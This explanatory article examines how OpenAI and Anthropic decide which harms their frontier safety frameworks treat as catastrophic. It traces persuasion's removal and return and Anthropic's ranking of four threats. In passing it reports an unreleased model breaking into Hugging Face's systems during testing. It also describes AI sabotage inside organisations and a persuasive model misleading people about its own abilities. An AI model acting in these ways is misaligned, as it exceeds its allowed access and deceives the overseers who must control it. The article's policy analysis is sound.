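# Who Decides Which Harms Count as Catastrophic in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

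## What a safety framework is and where its list of harms is chosen

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer identifies severe risks from its most capable models, known as frontier models, and decides what safeguards those risks need. The best-known frameworks come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each framework has a short list of harms, a level of model ability for each harm, and a promise about what the company will do when a model reaches that level.

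The promise is conditional. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, gives the standard example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the developer brings in stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. A company can make such a promise years before any model is dangerous, without predicting when one will be. But the choice of which harms to list matters a great deal, because no test result can trigger the promised safeguards for a harm that isn't on the list.

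### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Governments then asked the rest of the industry to do the same. At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a framework and to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme case, a company that could not keep risk below its thresholds would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would define those thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries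 agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, including for models that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Legislators have since made safety frameworks compulsory for some developers. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody yet knows what counts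 as a violation.

Companies revise these frameworks often, so any description of which harms a company treats as catastrophic needs a date. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new edition in August 2026.

### Five choices behind a list

A developer arrives at its list by making five choices in order: how bad a harm must be, what other criteria it must meet, which categories to name, which threat models to write within each category, and how capable a model must be before safeguards begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest place to trace one harm, a novice making a known biological weapon, through all five choices because it contains every step.

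OpenAI begins with a severity threshold, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological weapons meet this threshold because OpenAI estimates that the worst agents could kill millions, even though a given attempt might kill nobody. The UK's National Risk Register sets a lower threshold, classing an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It would therefore cover an attack that killed 500 people, injured few others and did little economic damage, although the same attack would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic gives no figure. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*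 (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out the criteria that large developers broadly share for choosing which harms to list. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Besides being severe, a harm should have a credible pathway and either happen quickly or be irreversible, and the model should add something that existing tools do not. OpenAI's own criteria are similar but also require that the relevant ability be measurable.

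The scenario of a novice using a model to make a pathogen meets each criterion. A pathway can be credible even when the event is unlikely, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. Testers can also measure the ability, for instance through "uplift trials", which Anthropic has used to see how much access to a model helps beginners. The focus is on novices because the model must add something new. A model's help could change a lot for a person with one or two years of relevant study, but it changes little for a state laboratory of trained virologists, who could make a known agent without AI.

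OpenAI then places the harm in its "Biological and Chemical" category. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in its Research Categories, which it studies but does not track with the same thresholds. OpenAI says elsewhere that this is because people outside classified programmes cannot fully study nuclear weapons development. The grouping also affects how OpenAI tests for biological and chemical threats. It prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be worse, and it uses the results as the indicator for chemical threats too.

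Within each category, the company writes threat models, which are paths from a model's ability, through an actor or the model itself, to a specific harm. Analysts can start from a disaster and work back to what AI might contribute, or start from an ability and work forward. The Forum recommends doing both, with the help of forecasts, outside experts and tabletop exercises. Meta's threat model for novices describes small groups with low or moderate skill who can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. A threat model can leave out a particular harm even when its category is listed. OpenAI's path for novices ends in more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents, so it does not cover a well-meaning amateur who lets a pathogen escape, though the company does mention accidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

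The last choice is the capability threshold. At OpenAI's High level, a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic similarly describes a model that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help to a person of medium skill, while its Critical level covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for someone of low skill.

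All such wording depends on a baseline for comparison. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, so a model's assistance counts even if every rival's model offers the same. Meta compares its models with whatever exists now, including other frontier models. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while a careless one carries on, but a moving baseline invites what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk without crossing the line and several together make the world much more dangerous. Despite its fixed baseline, OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, provided it confirms that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

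### What a place on the list brings

Companies test models for each listed harm before release, and often during training. They can still release a model that crosses the capability threshold if they judge the safeguards good enough. For the novice case, OpenAI requires security controls against theft of the model and protections against misuse before outside release. Anthropic describes its protections in more detail: automated filters on requests and answers, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, payments to people who find ways round the filters, and continual attempts by testers to break them.

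Companies have applied these measures before anyone showed that a model had crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This rule heavily favours listed harms, because doubt about them is enough to trigger safeguards, while an unlisted harm can have documented victims and still trigger nothing in the framework.

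Listing a harm can also slow a company down, and the clearest case so far is in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing development of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. By 19 August the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had placed at that level. OpenAI already had a threshold for cyberattack and a rule for what to do when a model reached it, but the list does not fully explain the pause. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also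 pointed to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A promise to delay may come with conditions. Anthropic promises to delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances, but outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

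Listing a harm in a framework also leads to reporting on it. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must cover at least the threat models named in its policy. The EU Code and the California law both provide for reports of serious incidents.

Developers still manage harms that their frameworks leave off the list. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many harms below its severity threshold, and Anthropic leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Developers forbid certain uses, filter content, watch for abuse and close accounts. Fraud, privacy and discrimination laws also apply, mostly after someone has been harmed. But for these harms, companies usually haven't committed in advance to hold a model back once it reaches a certain level of ability. Bengio and colleagues name unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery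 among the prominent risks that get less emphasis in the frameworks.

There is a decent case for reserving the special treatment for a short list of harms. It requires a lot of resources. OpenAI estimates that its new continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needs of the work it covers. A company that halted development over every harm would never release anything, and one that spread its specialists over fifty categories might test none of them well. These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they don't establish which harms should be on it.

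### Estimates and value judgements

Part of the answer is factual. It depends on whether the model raises a novice's chance of success, how many people would try, and how many people they would kill. Evidence on these questions is thin, and the Forum concedes that when developers put numbers on such risks, they often rely on expert consultation rather than historical data. Better experiments could still narrow the disagreement.

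How much help is "meaningful", whether the threshold should be thousands of deaths, and whether to count deaths and dollars rather than lost privacy or a corrupted election are judgements about which losses matter, and to whom. No experiment can settle them. Weighing harms against benefits requires the same kind of judgement, since the biological knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop drugs, and those who gain from the drugs may not be those most exposed to an attack.

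The Forum argues in partial reply that governments generally acknowledge the listed risks, sometimes with the backing of international law, whereas culture shapes how people see many other harms from AI. This is persuasive for biological weapons, since hardly anyone needs a public debate to conclude that a man-made epidemic would be terrible. But people can agree that a harm is terrible and still disagree about how much risk of it to accept and whether it deserves attention ahead of something else. The Forum itself says that decisions about acceptable risk need public discussion and a wide range of participants.

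Current frameworks make that discussion hard. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. A tolerance for the novice case might set a maximum yearly chance of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. A critic could then argue that the company's risk estimate is wrong or that the maximum is too high, and everyone would know which was in dispute. When a framework uses only words like "severe" and "acceptable", the two disputes are hard to separate. Developers can fairly answer that nobody knows the probabilities well enough for such precision. That justifies wide error bars on the estimate, but it is a weaker reason for not setting a tolerance, because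 a company can say how much risk it would accept before it knows how much it is taking.

For now, company leaders make the judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model.

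## OpenAI: persuasion removed from one list and restored to another

OpenAI has published a list of catastrophic harms since December 2023. Persuasion was on it for sixteen months before OpenAI removed it. In May 2026 it reappeared, as "harmful manipulation", on a second list that the company wrote to satisfy regulators.

OpenAI's first list, in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to act, copy itself and do AI research with little human help.

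OpenAI used "persuasion" to mean the risk of a model convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, such as a long private conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI worried largely that a model could produce it at almost no cost. It therefore graded models by the level of human persuasion they could match. A model rated Low could match a poor article, and one rated Medium could match an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with an ordinary stranger. At High, a model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

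OpenAI would release only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored High or below. In one of its two worked examples, a model reached High on persuasion. The company would hold the model back until safeguards brought the score down to Medium, and would tighten security to prevent foreign disinformation groups from stealing it.

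OpenAI assessed GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could speak as well as write, for persuasion in both text and audio. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating it borderline Medium for persuasion and Low in every other category. A model's overall score was its highest score in any category, so persuasion alone raised GPT-4o's overall score to Medium, which was still low enough for release.

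OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its thresholds were speculative and its list "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had looked for the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and it promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns". But it set no criteria for including a harm, so an outsider could not have worked out why persuasion was on the list and, say, mass surveillance was not.

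### Five tests for election manipulation

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, added the missing tests. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It also replaced the 2023 wording, severe harm to "many individuals", with a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and left the dollar figure unchanged.

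In the same edition, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail. Election manipulation, which OpenAI had used to justify the category in 2023, is a good test case for those criteria.

OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal path from a frontier model to severe harm. Suppose a group uses a model to hold millions of tailored conversations before a close election and changes the result. For the harm to count as severe, the new government would then have to start a war, turn on part of its population or wreck the economy. That path is long, and much of it depends on what people choose to do after the vote. But the test requires only that a path exist, so it hardly excludes election manipulation.

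Measurability is a bigger problem. OpenAI had already measured persuasive ability, but version 2 calls for evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Testers can find out whether a chatbot changes more minds than an op-ed does, but whether it could swing a national vote also depends on how many people talk to it, what rival campaigns do and how close the race is. An outside AI safety researcher interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) called persuasion difficult to evaluate before release. OpenAI's biological tests are proxies too, but a laboratory protocol is closer to a pathogen than an argument is to an election result. The measurability requirement therefore gives OpenAI a respectable but inconclusive reason to leave persuasion off the tracked list.

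A manipulated election need not kill anyone, but it deprives voters of a freely chosen government. OpenAI's severity test seems at first to exclude this harm, because it counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The economic threshold seems easier to reach, since a change of government in a large country can easily move hundreds of billions of dollars. But to call that damage, OpenAI would have to take a side on the new government's policies, which a company would understandably rather avoid.

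However, OpenAI does not require the harm to be direct. It tracks AI self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". If harm through an unpredictable chain of later events is enough to include self-improvement, it should arguably be enough to include election manipulation. Severity is a strong reason to exclude election manipulation if only direct harm counts, but a weak one under the standard OpenAI used for self-improvement.

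The net new test excludes very little, because OpenAI asks whether the outcome was already achievable at that scale, by that actor and for that cost, with earlier tools such as those of 2021. Governments and campaigns manipulated voters long before language models, but a handful of people in 2021 could not have held a million personal conversations for the price of some computing. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 because models would make it cheap. Biological weapons qualify for the list under the same wording, even though states could make them without AI.

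The last test requires that severe harm be immediate or have no feasible remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that only this test could technically exclude persuasion. He traces the requirement to Meta, whose earlier framework OpenAI acknowledges as an influence on its criteria. He agrees that a harm people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation, but he objects that persuasion can disable the remedy, because people whom a model has convinced will not want to undo what it convinced them of.

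The test works roughly as OpenAI would want for ordinary influence operations, because journalists expose them, opponents answer them, and voters get another chance in a few years. It works much less well for a model at the old High level, which could help put into office the people who control the courts and the next election. So the answer depends on how persuasive OpenAI expects models to become, and version 2 contains no forecast of that.

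OpenAI's wording suggests that it thought persuasion failed the test of severity, although Mowshowitz reaches a different conclusion by elimination. Just before saying that persuasion did not fit, the company wrote that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms". Under either reading, the decision required considerable judgement, and a different group could have applied the same five tests and kept persuasion in.

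### Why nuclear risk got a research category and persuasion did not

OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework even if it failed one of the five tests. In version 2, OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there in the same revision.

A nuclear weapon would clearly cause severe harm, but OpenAI said that secrecy keeps outsiders from fully studying the threat and that a builder needs fissile material and specialised equipment as well as information. Mowshowitz was content with this change because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and thinks a company has to prioritise.

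For each research category, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on ways of measuring the capability and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group also periodically considers whether the evidence justifies a change to the framework. OpenAI did not extend any of this to persuasion, although it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities. If the only problem had been that persuasion is hard to measure, it would have belonged among the research categories, alongside nuclear weapons.

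OpenAI says that it "may decide" to track or research a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm, so it does not have to list even a dangerous capability. But to leave persuasion off both lists, OpenAI also had to judge either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm or that the company should deal with it some other way. Its stated reasons mostly support the second.

### The argument over removal

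OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, said that the company would handle persuasion through its other rules. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bans using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations after release. In version 2 itself, OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, citing its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

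This argument has some merit. Models ordinarily write things like a persuasive essay about a tax. Such an essay becomes part of an influence operation because of who sends it, under what false name and to how many people. OpenAI can see some of this in account activity, but almost none of it in tests before release. The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to deal with the problem through the terms of service, and described persuasion as more amorphous and ambivalent than biological or cyber risk. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

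But OpenAI can only monitor accounts it can see. Its 2023 worked example included the danger that a disinformation group would steal the model, and a thief running a private copy would leave no record with OpenAI. When OpenAI removed the category, it also dropped its promise to tighten security when a model became highly persuasive.

Mowshowitz focuses on the top of the old scale. He agrees that other teams and society at large should deal with moderately persuasive models. But he does not believe society could cope with a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, and he notes that such a model could presumably also persuade people that it lacked this ability. A company therefore needs to watch for the ability long before it arrives. OpenAI could answer that nobody has shown such a model is coming, but that would be a better argument for making persuasion a research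 category than for giving it no category at all.

Shyam Krishna, a research leader at the policy institute RAND Europe, was more cautious in his comments to Goldman and Kahn. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or bringing it under its existing rules on development and use. He said it remained to be seen how that would play out in politics.

Others were blunter. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems approached them. GPT-4o somewhat supports Bogen's worry, because persuasion was the only category in which it was rated above Low. There is less support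 for Etzioni's suspicion, because a Medium rating did not block a release. Keeping persuasion on the list would have required some testing of each model and delayed a release only if a model reached High.

Courtney Radsch, a specialist in AI ethics, raised a different objection, arguing that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people in authoritarian states. This challenges the severity threshold itself, because a company that counts deaths across a whole population can miss a grave danger to particular people within it.

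### A second list, written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for regulators in California and the EU. The framework has the same four risk categories as the EU Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The framework put persuasion back on a public list thirteen months after OpenAI found that it did not fit the company's own criteria.

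OpenAI's new entry on harmful manipulation is less detailed than the others. For cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. For manipulation, it has written one short paragraph and set no tier, although it warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially. It calls its approach exploratory because of the area's "nascency".

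Nascency is an odd explanation for OpenAI to give, because it published four levels of persuasion in 2023 and rated a model against them in 2024. It had called those levels speculative, and they described how persuasive a model was without estimating how much harm would follow. But OpenAI could have used them as a rough starting point. It published its tiers for loss of control even though those tiers, except the ones on self-improvement, are also exploratory.

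OpenAI's more substantial reason is that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. This repeats its 2025 argument and has the same weakness. The argument explains why the safeguards should differ, but a company that relies on monitoring could still say what level of ability or pattern of misuse would make it restrict a model.

The table shows where each harm stood in the three documents. In the newest one, OpenAI treats nuclear weapons rather like manipulation, because it includes them in the CBRN category but mentions only biological and chemical threats in the upper two tiers.

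| Harm | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed, three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Listed, no specific upper tiers |
| Persuasion or harmful manipulation | Tracked | Neither tracked nor a research category | Listed, no tiers |
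| AI self-improvement | Tracked under model autonomy | Tracked | Listed under loss of control, three tiers |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked under model autonomy | Research category | Falls under loss of control, exploratory tiers |

The EU Code is a likelier reason for the return of manipulation than Californian law, which defines catastrophic risk by the deaths and financial damage from a single incident. Legal pressure made OpenAI name election interference as a systemic risk and publicly admit that it is still in the "early stages" of working out how to assess it. The company also commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and to planning how to fix any failure to follow the Code. A regulator can now question OpenAI about written statements that did not exist in 2025.

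The effect on releases is much harder to find. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and formally this covers manipulation. But because manipulation has no tiers, no test result would show that a model is too manipulative to release. OpenAI also says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Persuasion is still missing from that document, so the company has added manipulation to its list for regulators without changing its own view of what is catastrophic.

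### Who can change the list

The first edition made OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests and wrote a monthly report, mainly responsible for proposing changes. The team had to look out for unknown unknowns and make the case for any new category. Anyone proposing a change to the framework had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group then assessed the case, and the company's leadership made the decision.

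In version 2, OpenAI kept the chain but dropped the requirement to summarise the evidence on both sides. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, but changes do not need its approval in advance.

The Safety Advisory Group has limited independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair to renewable one-year terms. The chair has the final word within the group. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". This arrangement is useful in an emergency, when a committee that could block action might do serious damage, but it also applies to changing the list of harms, which is rarely urgent.

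Outsiders only advise. OpenAI says it takes feedback from academic researchers, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government "where appropriate". It doesn't say what any of them advised about persuasion. Its public explanation is one paragraph in version 2 and shorter notes in the change log and the announcement. OpenAI doesn't disclose in any of these what evidence the Safety Advisory Group saw or whether any member disagreed.

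The process for changing the regulators' list is different. The Safety Advisory Group can propose a change, but so can the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and several other executives. OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the document needs. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for following the EU Code. The company promises to publish its justification for each material change within 30 days, which it does not promise for the Preparedness Framework.

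Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, along with the company's reply that the team remains. Whether the team still exists matters for the list because in 2023 its job included arguing for harms that nobody had yet thought to include.

### The framework since the summer of 2026

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, as OpenAI had warned might happen in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, an unreleased model other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated what it could do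 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023.

OpenAI nevertheless used the existing edition when it placed Astra at the Critical level two weeks later. Its 2025 wording says a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" to reach that level. The 2023 wording had required this across all software projects. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release under the same framework. By then it had also restarted the large training run it had paused.

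OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors them inside the company and protects against misuse after release. In version 2, OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.

There is also little sign that the rewrite will reopen the question of persuasion. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that the next edition would bring together its safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security, and would better reflect the abilities of future models, but it did not mention persuasion.

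## Anthropic: a few priority threats chosen by expected damage

Unlike OpenAI, which applies five tests to each harm, Anthropic ranks harms against one another and concentrates on the few that rank highest. Anthropic described this method in an appendix to its first *Risk Report* (February 2026).

The report accompanied version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI writes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains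 that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

Risk Reports are the main new requirement. In each report, Anthropic must give its reasoning on how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place and whether their benefits justify the risk. It estimates both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate matters because a company that made only the first could excuse almost any model by pointing to its rivals.

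### The four threats

| Threat | Path to catastrophe | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | AI accelerates research enough to upset the balance of power, or to let a model with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe | Very low |
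| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gave novel weapons the highest rating of the four, even though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help a well-resourced team make them.

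Anthropic had changed the list before, in October 2024, when it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation. OpenAI made a similar change six months later. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group, but version 3 names only chemical and biological weapons.

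### Ranking by expected damage

Anthropic's first criterion is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. The company mentions one way to combine the two, expected damage, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability.

In an invented example, an AI-assisted outbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 5 million people and a 1 in 100 chance of ending after killing 100. Its expected toll is 5,001 deaths a year, all but one of them from the larger outbreak. Bad medical advice from chatbots has a 90% chance each year of killing 2,000 people, for an expected toll of 1,800. The outbreak therefore ranks first by expected deaths, although it would kill nobody in almost every year.

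If the chance of the large outbreak falls to 1 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the outbreak's total drops to 501 expected deaths, and bad medical advice ranks first. The order switches at a chance of about 1 in 2,800.

Nobody has data that could distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for an event that has never happened, so the ranking of threats can depend on a guess. Anthropic is fairly open about this, saying that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally about which threats would score highly. An outsider would need those estimates to dispute the ranking, but the appendix contains none.

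Bad medical advice would probably stay off Anthropic's list even if it ranked first in expected damage, because the policy covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic therefore uses expected damage only to rank harms it already considers catastrophic. A reasonable argument for this restriction is that a society can notice and respond to 2,000 deaths a year, but might never recover from a large enough disaster. That argument depends on a judgment about which losses matter most, which can't be derived from expected damage alone.

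Sabotage needs a different calculation because the act itself may not kill anyone. Anthropic prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that likelihood were 2%, sabotage that just met this threshold would raise it to 3%, adding half as much expected damage as the original risk.

The same reasoning could apply to election manipulation, which might also make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic counts a model that corrupts decisions inside a major government as one path to sabotage, but its four threats don't include a person using a model to mislead that government's voters. Anthropic may well believe that misleading voters adds much less risk, but it would have to defend that estimate.

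The second criterion is that AI must clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create. For novel weapons, Anthropic now uses a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does. It compares what people could do with a model's help to what they could do if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

### The check against history

Anthropic also checks each threat against historical analogies. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

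This is a sensible discipline because it is easy to invent a frightening scenario, such as a plot to poison a city's reservoir. If people have had the means for decades and few have tried, the analyst should find out what stopped them. If the obstacle was getting enough poison, a chatbot adds little to the risk.

Without the exception, the check would count heavily against biological weapons. Terrorists have rarely used them and have never killed thousands of people with them. Anthropic's specific reason is that the main barrier to developing novel weapons is a shortage of human expertise, which a capable model could supply. Natural pandemics also show how much damage a pathogen can do once it spreads.

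Anthropic listed automated research and sabotage by AI, though neither has any comparable history. So the check does not exclude harms without precedent, but someone has to supply a convincing reason for each one. An AI company employs many people who can explain in detail how a model might tamper with training code, and probably fewer who can say what will happen to a generation that grows up confiding in chatbots. That kind of harm could be just as new and serious, but rank low because nobody had worked out how it would unfold.

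Anthropic then considers other factors, including how hard it would be to foresee a threat and respond in time. This is a fair reason to put sabotage ahead of job losses, because a successful act of sabotage may go unnoticed until much later, while job losses show up in employment figures.

Anthropic also considers how far work on one threat would help with others. It expects its work on sabotage to give it early experience with problems that will matter for other risks. Its policy singles out automated AI research partly because rapid progress in AI could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Choosing threats this way makes good use of a limited staff, but it also favours harms that resemble those the company already works on.

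### The case for a short list

Anthropic assigns many other harms to separate programmes. Its Safeguards researchers work on child safety, political bias, suicide and self-harm, and models that encourage users' delusions. The Economic Index tracks how AI spreads through the labour market and how that might affect jobs. A threat intelligence team watches for misuse, including cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud.

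Anthropic argues that extra focus on a few risks is a more promising way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that these safeguards often partly carry over to other risks. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic built its strongest filters for requests and answers to stop people from making biological and chemical weapons. By September 2026, it had safeguards that blocked certain tasks in cybersecurity as well as biology, according to the *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model.

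But focusing on four threats did not prevent a serious failure on one of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people took part, and only their own employers had vetted them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

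The public learned of this from the second Risk Report, published in August 2026. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose noteworthy lapses in the safeguards that its reports describe. That rule would not cover a similar lapse in Anthropic's protections against fraud, for example, unless the company chose to include fraud in a report.

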